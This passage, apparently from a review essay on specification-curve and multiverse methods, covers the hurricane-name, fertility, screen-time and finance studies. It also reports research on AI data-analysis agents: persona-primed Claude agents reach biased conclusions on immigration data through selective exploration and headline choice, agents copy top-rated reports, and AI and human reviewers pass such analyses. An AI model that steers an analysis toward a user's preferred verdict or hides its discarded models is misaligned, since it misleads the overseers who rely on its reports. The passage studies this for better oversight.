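|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes with female names kill more people | 1.63 more deaths (p = 0.459) | 1,704 of 1,728 (p = 0.156) | 37 (p = 0.850) |
| Applicants with Black names get fewer calls | 3.1 percentage points fewer (p < 0.002) | 90 of 90 (p = 0.125) | 85 (p < 0.002) |
| Applicants with Black names gain less from a better CV | 2.0 percentage points less (p = 0.030) | 79 of 90 (p = 0.13) | 13 (p = 0.162) |

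The middle column shows that agreement in sign is weak evidence. All 90 estimates of the gap in calls have the same sign, but this also happens in about a quarter of the shuffled datasets. (The p-value is 0.125 because each of those ties counts as half.) The other two measures support the gap well. The claim about better CVs passes on the median but fails on the number of significant results, so the conclusion depends on which summary the auditor chooses. An auditor who chooses after seeing all three p-values has the same freedom as the analyst under audit.

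Later software replaces the count of signs with a combined Z score. R-universe's *Inference with specification curve analysis*, a guide to one such package, lists it beside the median effect and the share of significant results. The method converts each specification's p-value to a z-score, which gives the distance of the result from zero in standard errors, and then combines the K scores:

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_K) / √K

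If 100 independent tests each gave a z-score of 1, Z would be 10, which is overwhelming evidence. Running one such test 100 times would also give a Z of 10, but the evidence would be no stronger than a single z-score of 1. Specifications on one dataset fall between these cases, so the auditor compares Z with its values in the simulated datasets instead of using the usual tables. Unlike a count of significant results, Z hardly changes when a p-value moves from 0.051 to 0.049. The 2015 paper did not calculate Z for the hurricanes.

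Shuffling suits experiments, where the researcher assigned the treatment at random. With observational data, the auditor can subtract each specification's estimated effect from the outcome to create data with a true effect of zero, then draw new samples from those data. The subtraction works only for models that are linear in the outcome.

The simulation also protects against some badly chosen models. Simonsohn and colleagues generated data with no effect and analysed them with five regressions whose assumptions the data violated. Each regression had a false positive rate above 40%, while the joint test's rate stayed at or just above 5%.

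Shuffling assumes that any storm could have received any name. This is not quite true of the hurricanes, because Atlantic storms had only female names from 1953 to 1978. The supplement mentions the change in 1979 but reverses the sexes. A high joint p-value also does not show that names are harmless, because the data cover fewer than 100 storms and the median specification still puts the effect at 1.63 extra deaths. These data therefore do not support Jung's claim, but they do not show that it is false.

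### The multiverse of datasets

Steegen et al. (2016) introduced the name "multiverse analysis" in *Increasing Transparency*. They focused on the work that comes before model fitting, and wanted to show that researchers partly construct their data through decisions about categories and exclusions.

Their example was a pair of studies in which Kristina Durante and colleagues reported that single women were less religious at fertile times of the month, while women in relationships were more religious. The pattern was significant among the 275 women in the first study (p = 0.012) and the 502 in the second (p = 0.004).

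Steegen et al. identified five choices the team had made in preparing the data: which days count as fertile, how to estimate the start of the next period, who counts as single, whether to drop women with irregular cycles, and whether to drop those unsure of their dates. Where they could, they took the alternatives from other papers by Durante and her collaborators, so the original team would find it hard to call them unreasonable. The first study gave 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. Steegen et al. discarded 60 as inconsistent, such as those that excluded women based on their reported cycle length but used a calculated length to date the next period.

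Of the 120 remaining datasets, 7 gave a significant result. In the second study, 88 of 210 (42%) did. The shares for voting and political donations were 46% and 57%.

This method differs from a specification curve in three ways. Steegen et al. varied only how they prepared the data and kept the original statistical model, though they noted that an auditor could vary both. They displayed p-values, whereas a specification curve shows the size of each estimate. They also offered no joint test. They suggested the average p-value as a rough summary, and they interpret it as the p-value of a hypothetical preregistered study with randomly chosen options.

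Their approach is more useful for finding what to fix. Much of the variation came from one ambiguous answer on the questionnaire, "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe a single woman or one in a relationship. A clearer question would have removed the need to choose between those readings and cut the 120 combinations to 40, which preregistration could not have done.

### A dispute over the list

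In both of these cases, the audit weakened a surprising claim that few people had a stake in defending. The list of specifications received much closer scrutiny when Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski used the method to study teenagers' screen time in a January 2019 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The University of Oxford announced the result under the title *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing, new study finds* (2019).

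They had good reasons for using a specification curve. Orben explains in *Improving Transparency*, a thesis chapter based on the same work, that the data came from three large public surveys in the United States and Britain. Anyone could download them, so no researcher could prove they had formed a hypothesis before looking at the data. The surveys covered 355,358 adolescents, and in samples that large even correlations below 0.01 can be statistically significant. The important question was how large the association was, and researchers had published conflicting answers from the same data.

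Screen time was negatively associated with well-being and explained at most 0.4% of its variation, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.06. Orben judged this probably too small to justify a change in policy. She also ran comparison specifications for sleep, eating breakfast and drug use, so that readers could compare the size of the association with those for familiar activities.

Jean Twenge and colleagues replied in the same journal in 2020 that the choice of specifications had made the association look smaller than it is. They objected to combining television with social media, combining girls with boys, and adjusting for variables that screen time might affect. In 2022 Twenge and different co-authors published their own specification curve, which separated the types of media and the sexes. They found stronger links between social media and poor mental health, especially among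 girls.

Some of these objections are about the estimand. The five technology measures in the British survey included whether the teenager owned a computer and how many hours of television they watched. An average over all five describes technology in general, which may be what a government wants to know when it considers limits on screen time, but it is a poor guide to whether Instagram harms girls. A specification that tests for harm to girls from Instagram addresses a different question, so it is not a robustness check on the overall average. The same confusion arose in the football study.

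The argument about controls is harder to settle. Orben's list of controls includes how close teenagers are to their parents. If heavy phone use weakens that bond and the weaker bond makes teenagers unhappy, adjusting for closeness removes part of the effect. But if teenagers who are already distant from their parents use their phones more and feel worse, leaving closeness out exaggerates the effect. Both could be true, and a survey that measures everything at once cannot show how much each contributes.

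### Which options are interchangeable?

A specification curve treats the options at each fork as arbitrary. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, object that researchers rarely check whether they are. They sort decisions into three types:

- **Type E (equivalent).** The auditor has good reason to expect every option to answer the same question about equally well, so all of them belong in the set.
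- **Type N (not equivalent).** Theory or knowledge of the measurements shows that some options are better than others, and the worse ones should stay out.
- **Type U (uncertain).** The auditor has no strong grounds for either view, or suspects a difference but cannot tell which option is better. Running them all is reasonable if the report calls the exercise exploratory.

Two options may not be equivalent because one measures the concept less well, they estimate different effects, or one is less precise. Orben and Przybylski's curve includes an example of poor measurement. One of their well-being measures was a 25-item questionnaire with a reliability of about 0.80, meaning about 80% of the variation in scores is signal and the rest is noise. But the set also included single items and small combinations of items. Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate the reliability of a single item at 0.14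 and of four items at 0.39, and count more than 15,000 of these shortened measures in the set.

Noise in a measure shrinks its observed correlations by a factor equal to the square root of the measure's reliability. If the true correlation between screen time and well-being were −0.10, the full questionnaire would give about −0.09 and a single item about −0.04, even with a perfect measure of screen time. Noise in the short versions would then pull the typical estimate towards zero. In a separate analysis of other outcomes, the same two researchers used only full scales.

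Bad options also compound across choices. If an auditor treats five two-way choices as arbitrary when one option is better each time, only 1 specification in 32, or 3%, uses the better option throughout. With three options per choice, the share falls to 0.4%. Del Giudice and Gangestad call the result a "black hole", an analysis so large that it looks exhaustive but hides a real effect.

### How a wrong control moves the median

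The reading club shows how this can mislead an auditor. Suppose the club raises scores by about 3 points, 2.5 of them because members read more at home. The auditor adjusts for last year's score in every analysis and varies three defensible choices: who counts as a member, whether to keep pupils who changed school, and whether to keep near-zero scores. The eight estimates are 2.4, 2.6, 2.8, 2.9, 3.1, 3.2, 3.4 and 3.6 points. Each has a standard error of about 1 point, so all eight are statistically significant.

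The auditor then adds a fork with the option of adjusting for the hours that pupils read at home this spring, since pupils who read more do better. But the club works by getting pupils to read more, so comparing members with non-members who read for just as long removes that part of the benefit. Each of the eight new estimates is 2.5 points lower. A third option at the same fork, adjusting for library books borrowed this spring, has the same effect.

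| Specifications in the set | Number | Median estimate | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid specifications only | 8 | 3.0 | 8 (100%) |
| Plus those that adjust for hours read | 16 | 1.75 | 8 (50%) |
| Plus those that adjust for books borrowed | 24 | 0.8 | 8 (33%) |

The data have not changed and the club is as effective as before, but an auditor who reads only the last row would report a small benefit that disappears in two-thirds of analyses. A joint test on the median of 0.8 would not reveal the mistake, because medians from data without an effect would often be that far from zero by chance.

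An auditor can push the median up just as easily. If keen readers tend to join the club, adding enough specifications that leave out last year's score will make an ineffective club look effective. An agent could therefore reach a chosen verdict by correctly running a specification curve on a carefully selected list. Miao and colleagues let agents generate the specifications themselves, so the problem lies in the agent's list instead of the auditor's.

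### Defending the set

Defenders of these methods accept that the list depends on judgment. Steegen et al. reply that reporting one arbitrary combination does too, and misleads readers more because it hides the alternatives. They add that the options need not be equally good, since a reader with reason to prefer one can look at just the results that used it. In Durante's second study, most combinations give a significant result under one definition of the fertile days and few do under another, so a biologist who knows which definition is better can draw a firmer conclusion than from the overall 42%.

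This is a good answer for readers who see the whole display. In the reading-club example, the lower panel would show that every low estimate falls in the rows for hours read and books borrowed, and a teacher might spot the problem at once. The answer does not help an overseer who receives only a median, a percentage or a joint p-value. Where competent people disagree about a fork, the report should give a separate median for each option. Here the medians would be 3.0 with neither control and 0.5 with either one, so readers would examine the control rather than the supposed fragility of the effect.

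Simonsohn and colleagues hold that only an expert can draw up the list of specifications, and they never wanted it to include every conceivable one. They expect different experts to draw up different lists, but a specification curve can at least show whether two researchers disagree about which analyses are valid or have only reported different ones from similar lists. They also expected disagreements about controls to be mostly theoretical. According to Del Giudice and Gangestad, a 2018 version of Simonsohn and colleagues' paper advised against varying controls in most robustness tests. Much of the criticism is therefore aimed at how researchers have used the method.

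Selective reporting is also harder to hide in a family of analyses than in a single one. Researchers can preregister the whole list, which rules out adding or dropping specifications once the results are known. But preregistration would not have stopped the well-meaning auditor in the example, who could have registered hours of reading as a control.

Later work has tried to avoid leaving the list to one person. In *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Explore the Impact of Different Data-Processing and Analysis Decisions*, Heyman and colleagues (2025) note that a researcher can still add or omit specifications selectively. They propose a four-step procedure in which independent raters judge which specifications are equivalent, and they tried it on data from an international project on semantic priming, the tendency to recognise a word faster after seeing a related one. The procedure guards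 against a biased auditor better than against a shared mistake, since the raters might all think that adjusting for hours of reading sounds sensible. Raters also cannot judge an option that nobody has listed, which is why Balaji and colleagues extract forks from finished code.

Katrin Auspurg, who had run 486 specifications on the football data, argued in the title of a 2025 article that a few thoughtful models are a better test of robustness than billions of regressions. An agent can now script the hurricane test's 864,000 regressions in minutes, but an overseer checking the agent's claim still needs someone who understands hurricanes to justify each option on the list, preferably before the agent runs any of them.

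## Stock market data: 164 human teams and 150 AI agents

An overseer who has no expert to justify a list of specifications might give the same task to many agents and see whether they agree. Agreement is good evidence if the agents reached it separately, but much weaker evidence if they share a habit or copied one another. Researchers have studied both possibilities in finance, where a large study of human teams already existed.

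In *Nonstandard Errors*, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) gave 164 research teams records of 720 million trades in futures on the EuroStoxx 50, an index of large euro-area companies. The teams tested six hypotheses about whether the market had changed between 2002 and 2018. For each hypothesis, each team chose a measure and estimated its average yearly percentage change. Everyone who finished was guaranteed co-authorship, whether or not their results were significant.

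The nonstandard error here is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the teams' estimates. Menkveld and colleagues avoided the standard deviation because a few extreme answers would have dominated it, such as one team's estimate that market efficiency had risen by 74,491% a year. Multiplying a standard error by 1.35 gives the interquartile range of a normal distribution, which can be compared with the nonstandard error. The last column below applies this conversion to the teams' median reported standard error.

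| What might have changed | Median estimate (% a year) | Nonstandard error (points) | Spread from sampling error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −1.1 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| Realised spread, roughly what dealers earn per trade | 0.0 | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| Clients' share of trading volume | −3.3 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Realised spread on clients' orders | 0.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Share of clients' orders that execute immediately | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
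| Clients' trading revenue | 0.0 | 21.4 | 13.1 |

Sampling error and nonstandard error are about the same size overall, but nonstandard error is larger for more abstract questions. Clients' share of volume is close to a simple count because the data flag every client trade, while "market efficiency" could mean several things. A confidence interval from any one team covers only sampling error, and the teams underestimated how much it left out. When Menkveld and colleagues offered cash for accurate predictions of the standard deviation across teams' estimates, the average prediction was 72% too low.

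The teams then had three chances to revise their estimates: after receiving comments from two outside evaluators, after reading the five papers that evaluators had rated highest, and in a final submission that did not have to come from their own code. The nonstandard error fell by 47% over the three rounds. The declines at each step were mostly not significant, so the study can't show whether comments or good examples reduced it more. Some of the decline may also be due to deference, since the last step let a team adopt a number from a paper it admired.

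### Dollars or shares

In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) repeated the design in March 2026 with 150 Claude Code agents, 100 running Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6. The agents analysed every trade and price quote from 2015 to 2024 for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Each worked in a sealed container because agents had read each other's reports in trial runs without containers. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, while the human study used some 27 years of working time.

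One of the six questions was "Did daily trading volume change over time?" Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found that it grew by about 6.1% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found that volume fell by about 4.6% a year. Both groups calculated correctly. Suppose 100 million shares change hands at $200 each, for a total of $20 billion. A year later, 95.4 million shares change hands at $222.40, for about $21.2 billion. Volume has fallen by 4.6% in shares but risen by 6.1% in dollars, because the price rose by 11%.

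The interquartile range across all 150 agents was 10.7 percentage points, but it was only 0.25 among those that measured dollars and 0.11 among those that counted shares. The choice between dollars and shares accounts for 95% of the variation. The agents disagree about the estimand, as in the four readings of the football question, and more data would not settle it. The median of all 150 estimates, growth of 5.8%, matches the dollar answer rather than a compromise between the two, because more agents happened to choose dollars.

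Agreement among agents can be just as arbitrary. Half of the Sonnet agents and 80% of the Opus agents chose dollars. In a November 2026 follow-up, *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) gave the same task to 35 agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex or GPT-5.3-Codex, and 34 of them chose shares. If an overseer ran three agents and trusted a unanimous answer, that answer could depend on the model. At these rates, three Opus agents would all measure dollars, and report growth, about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Three Codex agents would all count shares, and so normally report a fall, about 92% of the time.

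Most of the Codex agents interpreted the word "volume" the same way, which explains why their interquartile range was only 1.7 points. The narrow range doesn't show that they were more reliable than the Claude agents on this question. The one Codex agent that measured volume in dollars found growth of 5.8%, almost the same as the Claude agents that did so.

### Styles of analysis

The two Claude models also had different habits. In an efficient market, prices follow a random walk, meaning that past movements do not help to predict the next one. An analyst can test this with the autocorrelation, which is the correlation between one return and the next and should be zero. Another test is the variance ratio:

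VR(q) = variance of returns over q periods / (q × variance of returns over one period)

Of the Sonnet agents, 87% used autocorrelation, while every Opus agent used the variance ratio, which should equal 1 if prices follow a random walk. Researchers who pick a model for its price or speed are therefore also picking a measure, probably without knowing it.

A smaller choice, whether to take the absolute value of autocorrelation, could reverse the direction of the result. If autocorrelation moves from −0.10 to −0.05, it has risen, but its absolute value has fallen. Agents that used the absolute value found a median increase of 1.6% a year, while those that kept the sign found a median decrease of 0.6%.

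The agents agreed much more closely on the quoted spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices. All 150 found that it had narrowed, and the median estimate was −6.2% a year for both the Claude and Codex agents. This agreement is more informative than the Codex agents' agreement on volume because the instructions defined how to measure the spread, so shared habits could affect the answer less.

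All the Claude agents took the same basic approach, fitting a straight-line trend by regression. In the human study, 58% of teams instead averaged the relative change from one period to the next when they tested market efficiency. The task asked for an average change per year, which may have steered the agents towards a trend line but did not require one. An overseer could read all 150 reports without learning that the other approach exists.

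### Reviewers and role models

Like the human teams, the agents revised their work after feedback. Two AI reviewers, one Sonnet and one Opus, scored each report and wrote comments on it. After that round, every agent saw the five reports with the highest scores. The table gives the interquartile range at each stage, in percentage points:

| Question | Working alone | After AI review | After the top five reports |
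|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 |
| Quoted spread | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Realised spread | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 |
| Trading volume | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 |
| Volatility within the day | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Price impact of trades | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 |

The agents responded to review, but it had almost no effect on the spread. Between the first two stages, 42% of them changed a measure, but they moved away from the median about as often as towards it. This doesn't necessarily mean the reviewers failed. Dollars and shares are both valid measures of volume, and a good reviewer would ask for both results instead of pushing everyone towards one.

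The top five reports had a much larger effect. Gao and Xiao describe a fall in spread of 80–99%, but only "within converging measure families", meaning groups of agents that used the same measure and moved closer together. Across all agents, the spread fell for three questions, stayed the same for one and rose for two.

The agents' changes in how they measured volume show that they were imitating the top reports. Two of those reports measured volume in dollars, two in shares and one in number of trades. After reading them, 78 of the 90 agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Only 14 of the 150 kept their original measure. If the reports had contained a good argument for one measure, the agents should have switched mostly in one direction. Instead, most of each group switched to the other group's measure, and the estimates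 within each group became nearly identical.

For price impact, four of the top five reports used the same measure, and 58 of the 60 agents that had used the main alternative switched to that measure. An overseer who saw only the final reports would find 99% of agents using one method and might mistake this for a professional consensus. The agreement came from five reports that AI reviewers had chosen, and Gao and Xiao did not test whether the reviewers favoured choices that their own models tend to make.

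A standard formula shows how much copying can cost. If n estimates are equally precise and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With 150 agents and a correlation of 0.1, that is about nine estimates. With a correlation of 0.5 it is two. Copying raises the correlation and narrows the spread at the same time, so the evidence gets weaker as it starts to look stronger. And because all 150 agents analyse the same trades, their agreement says nothing about sampling error, even if none of them copied.

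### GPT-5.2 on the original task

*AI “Errors”* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, March 2026) reports 158 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the six questions that the human teams had answered. The exchange that supplied the trading records did not allow the researchers to share them with an AI company, so GPT-5.2 wrote code from a description of the data and the researchers ran it on their own computers. The model could repair code that crashed, but unlike the Claude agents, it could not explore the data.

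| What might have changed | Median: humans / GPT-5.2 | Width of middle half: humans / GPT-5.2 | Width of middle 80%: humans / GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −1.1 / −0.2 | 6.7 / 4.2 | 27.3 / 7.5 |
| Realised spread | 0.0 / −0.2 | 7.5 / 8.4 | 28.4 / 25.7 |
| Clients' share of volume | −3.3 / −3.7 | 1.2 / 0.1 | 3.7 / 0.1 |
| Realised spread, clients | 0.1 / −0.8 | 5.9 / 5.9 | 27.1 / 16.2 |
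| Clients' immediate orders | 0.0 / 0.5 | 0.8 / 4.1 | 2.5 / 120.2 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 0.0 / 1.0 | 21.4 / 4.5 | 248.5 / 11.5 |

The human and AI distributions differ significantly for every question except the realised spread. Huang and colleagues describe the AI estimates as generally less dispersed. The middle 80% of estimates spans a narrower range for the AI agents than for the human teams on five of the six questions, but the middle half does so on only three, so much of the difference comes from GPT-5.2 giving fewer extreme answers.

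Clients' immediate orders are the exception. Gao and Xiao conjecture that the spread among agents is a lower bound on the spread among human researchers, because agents have similar training and people bring more varied backgrounds. Here the AI spread was five times the human one, which counts against the conjecture. When Huang and colleagues recalculated the estimates using only a standard list of forks, the middle half of the AI results shrank to a single value, so the wide spread must come from something the list omits.

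To find which forks separated humans from AI, the researchers multiplied two numbers for each option: how much estimates differ when an analyst chooses it, and how much more often GPT-5.2 chose it than people did. For market efficiency, the median estimate was 2.22 points higher in analyses that used a straight-line trend than in the rest. All 158 AI runs used one, compared with 36% of human teams. That gap is 64 percentage points, so the product is 2.22 × 0.64 = 1.42 points. By this measure, the choice between a trend line and relative changes mattered most. Like ForkSCOPE's scores, the measure cannot isolate the effect of a single fork.

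GPT-5.2 also rarely or never took several steps that many human teams took. When testing efficiency, a third of the human teams removed or capped extreme values and a quarter dropped the opening and closing minutes of trading, but no AI run did either. About a third of the human teams worked with daily figures, compared with 1% of the AI runs.

### When a narrow spread is an improvement

Avoiding relative changes probably made the AI estimates better. Suppose a measure alternates between 100 and 50 with no trend. Its changes alternate between −50% and +100%, so the average change is +25%. Compounding an average like that over a year of daily data can give an absurd answer. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages of curved functions, and it accounts for many of the most extreme human estimates. In the recalculated results, combining daily data with relative changes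 produced a long tail of large negative values for market efficiency and large positive ones for clients' share of volume. In a short post also titled *AI “Errors”*, Menkveld calls the missing negative tail a "benevolent type of AI error".

The same uniformity can hide uncertainty. When estimating clients' share of volume, every AI run fitted the same kind of trend and left extreme values alone, while some human teams made other choices that competent reviewers might accept. At least 80% of the AI estimates lay within about 0.1 points of each other, so an overseer might wrongly conclude that the answer was beyond dispute. Huang and colleagues warn that AI can be "confidently wrong" in this way when a question leaves a lot to the analyst's discretion.

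An auditor can't distinguish these two cases by the width of the spread, and has to ask why an option is missing. Averaging daily relative changes is a poor way to estimate a yearly trend, so Del Giudice and Gangestad would exclude it, and its absence is an improvement. Nobody has given a comparable reason for never measuring volume in dollars, so the Codex agents' near-unanimity hides a choice that readers should know about.

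In Huang and colleagues' phrase, "wrong" means different from what people do. James O'Donovan objected to this standard when he discussed the paper at a conference in June 2026. In his slides, *AI "Errors"* (2026), he points out that nobody knows the true answers, so a gap between humans and AI could mean that the AI failed, the humans failed or the question was vague. He would reserve "errors" for clear mistakes such as wrong units or faulty code, and call defensible but unusual choices "divergences". Huang and colleagues partly concede the point, since they take no position on which side is right. The gap remained when they compared GPT-5.2 with the best human work, but only eight teams qualified for that comparison.

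O'Donovan's second objection is more damaging to the comparison of spreads. The 164 teams were different people, while the 158 runs all came from one model. He compares the runs to one judge whose sentences differ from day to day, which should vary less than the sentences of many judges. The narrower AI spread may therefore be partly due to the study's design. Huang and colleagues also tried three other OpenAI models, which made similar choices, but they tested none from other companies.

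### Repeated runs and other providers

Results from a single model still vary enough to matter. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (Cui and Alexander, February 2026) reports 480 attempts at one task by six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models had to write code that combined 12 years of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, identified reappointments, and tested whether departments that made more appointments also reappointed people more often. Each combination of model, prompt and settings ran ten times.

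Results differed between runs with identical settings, even at a temperature of zero, which makes a model favour its most likely next word and which users often expect to give the same output every time. Most runs showed no significant relationship, matching a human analyst's result, but the estimates varied in size and sign, and a few runs would have led a reader to report a significant effect. Much of the variation began in data preparation, such as how the code sorted tied records or treated missing department names. The models wrote their code without seeing intermediate results, so agents that can check their work might handle such details better.

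Cui and Alexander recommend running every analysis several times, with models from at least two providers. Repeated runs reveal how much one model's results vary, while using several models reveals differences between them. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, the choice between Sonnet and Opus accounted for 45% of the variation in estimates of the quoted spread but only 9% for volume. Repeated runs of Sonnet would have exposed the ambiguity about volume, since its agents split evenly, but running Opus more times would not have produced an autocorrelation.

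Adding a second provider helps only to the extent that its models make different mistakes, and the evidence that they do is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer, which is a reason to mix developers. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested AI judges and found that those from different providers were about as correlated as those from the same one. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more favourable to consensus, which becomes more accurate as errors become less correlated. But consensus still has a "shared-error floor", the cases in which every model gives the same wrong answer and agreement cannot reveal the error.

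*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), for example, had three models classify students' difficulties in 100 items from maths tutoring conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus. These studies concern classification, grading and reasoning problems, so their results may not carry over exactly to data analysis, where there is often no single right answer.

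Using several models may be more helpful for finding the possible choices in an analysis than for voting on answers. In their November follow-up, Gao and Xiao had one agent list the possible choices in a published paper, a second judge which were valid, and others run the resulting specifications. They did this for ten papers at a median cost of $56 per paper. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol repeated the whole exercise, it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten. On one of the other four, it never proposed a control for trends that already differed between the groups, which the first system had included in every specification. The share of specifications that supported the paper's conclusion was 46% without that control and 10% with it.

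An auditor who merged the two lists would have caught the omission, but a merged list still lacks any approach that no model used. Most human teams averaged relative changes, but none of the 150 Claude agents or 158 GPT-5.2 runs did, so combining them would not have revealed that approach.

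## Immigration and welfare support: instructions that change conclusions

The agents in the stock market studies had neutral instructions, so their disagreements came from vague questions and from each model's tendencies. But users often have a view about the answer and may put it in the prompt. In 2026 two research teams tested how this affects an agent's conclusion. Both used survey data that dozens of human teams had already analysed, so the agents' results can be compared with theirs.

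In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams to test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policies. The data came from the International Social Survey Programme, which has asked people in 31 mostly rich countries whether the government should provide jobs, health care, housing and support for the old and the unemployed, and whether it should reduce income differences. Teams could measure immigration as the share of the population born abroad (stock) or the net change in that share (flow). They first reproduced an earlier study that had found no general effect, then submitted a plan for their own analysis before running it.

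The teams produced 1,253 estimates. Just over half were not significantly different from zero, a quarter were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for stock and flow, which brought the total to 89. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23 and called it untestable with these data in 12.

Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain why the estimates varied. They catalogued 166 decisions and used the 107 that at least three teams had made to predict the estimates. Research design choices accounted for 2.6% of the variance and the researchers' own characteristics for at most 1.2%, while 95.2% remained unexplained. Breznau and colleagues attributed the unexplained variance to many small decisions that no catalogue captures. But when they simulated 2,304 specifications by computer, 23 decisions explained only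 about 16% of the variance, even though the simulation involved no unrecorded decisions. Part of the unexplained variance may therefore come from how decisions combine, since a regression that adds up their separate effects probably misses much of their combined effect.

Some of the spread in results also came from the research question. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the study tests several hypotheses, because immigration might affect support for pensions and for housing differently. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had wanted to recreate a common situation in social science, not to find the best test.

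Teams with similar estimates could also reach different conclusions because they interpreted the numbers differently. The share of a team's tests that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions.

### Researchers' opinions and their results

Before the analysis began, the organisers asked participants whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) compares their answers with their teams' results. On a standardised scale, the average effect was 0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. Adjusting for the teams' academic disciplines, skills and experience widened the gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams from 0.033 to 0.085. Five design decisions accounted for about two-thirds of the difference.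 Other participants, who rated the models without knowing whose they were, gave both the pro- and anti-immigration teams lower scores than the moderate teams.

The 2022 paper had found no such link. Borjas and Breznau explain that its main regression adjusted for the teams' modelling choices, and opinions affect results through those choices. This is the mistake in the reading-club example, where adjusting for hours of reading removed most of the club's benefit. The adjustment can't be the whole explanation, because the 2022 paper also reported simple unadjusted correlations, and those were not significant either.

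The newer finding of an ideological effect may not hold. *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2026) reports that a coding error effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results contradict that finding. The effect is no longer statistically significant once the error is corrected. These data are therefore an unreliable benchmark for how much opinions bias human analysts.

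### Opposing beliefs and no instruction to cheat

Miao and colleagues gave Claude Code agents running Sonnet 4.6 one of two personas, with 20 agents per persona. One was a scientist who strongly believed immigration laws should be much tougher, and the other was a scientist who wanted them relaxed. In each prompt, the researchers included a matching belief about what the evidence generally shows and asked the agent to analyse the data rigorously, but they did not ask for a particular result.

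Every agent fitted ten models per round for ten rounds, looking at the results of each round before designing the next ten models. Each round began with a reminder to the agent to recall its perspective. After the last round, the agent picked one of its 100 models as its headline finding.

The anti-immigration agents tended to report negative effects and the pro-immigration agents positive ones, with an average gap of 0.020. For a one-percentage-point rise in the immigrant share, the two groups' estimates of the change in support therefore differed by an average of two percentage points. Among 42 human teams the gap was 0.028, so the agents' gap was 72% as large.

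That percentage is less precise than it looks, because Miao and colleagues sorted the human teams by how strongly they believed the hypothesis, not by their views on immigration law. Breznau and colleagues had found no significant link between that belief and the results. The gap between the two groups of agents is better established than the human gap. It was also far larger in statistical significance, with average z-scores differing by 5.7, compared with 0.6 for the human teams.

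Miao and colleagues tested whether the agents would disagree without a real pattern in the data. They shuffled the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey wave, much as the hurricane test had shuffled names. The two groups still differed by 0.008, or 40% of the gap in the real data.

The two groups' average estimates were nearly identical in the first round. They moved apart as the agents saw results and decided what to try next, which Miao and colleagues call exploration. The final pick, which they call selection, widened the gap further because agents chose models that fitted their persona better than their round-ten models did on average. Both stages contributed substantially to the gap in this experiment and in three others, on coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

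Each step could look reasonable in the logs. Two agents with opposing personas found nearly the same small negative association in their first simple models. The anti-immigration agent recorded it as a consistent sign that immigration lowers welfare support. The pro-immigration agent suspected that lasting differences between countries were distorting it, and decided to compare each country with itself over time. A reviewer would approve of that decision. The bias is that the agents treated similar results differently, since the anti-immigration agent had the same reason for doubt but did not mention it.

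Pro-immigration agents also used flow measures more often and stock measures less often, and flows tended to give positive estimates. The gap was similar when every agent had to estimate the effect of the migrant stock on one combined score of welfare support, so a vague question was not its main cause. In the football analyses, by contrast, fixing the estimand had brought the results much closer together. Codex agents running GPT-5.4 produced a similar gap.

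### What the reviewers passed

Before any review, a Claude agent checked each headline script and repaired faulty standard errors. A Codex agent with GPT-5.4 then read a summary of the outcome, sample, controls and model, and passed or failed the analysis. It passed 137 of 160 analyses (86%) across the four questions, and pass rates did not differ significantly between opposing personas. The gaps reported above come only from analyses that passed.

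Three reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics also judged each of 40 analyses from the same kind of summary, without knowing that an AI had produced the analyses. Thirty-one of the 40 (78%) received a pass from at least two reviewers.

These reviews are good evidence that a biased choice can look like a reasonable analysis, but weaker evidence that the analyses were sound. Agreement among the human reviewers averaged only 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, but a reviewer that passed everything would have agreed on 31. The standard was also generous, since reviewers had to judge whether a competent researcher could defend the analysis as one reasonable option. The summaries described only the chosen model, so no reviewer could see the 99 that the agent had passed over.

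Miao and colleagues therefore propose comparing a reported result with the whole set of specifications that agents produce, using a measure they call the m-value.

### An instruction to find support

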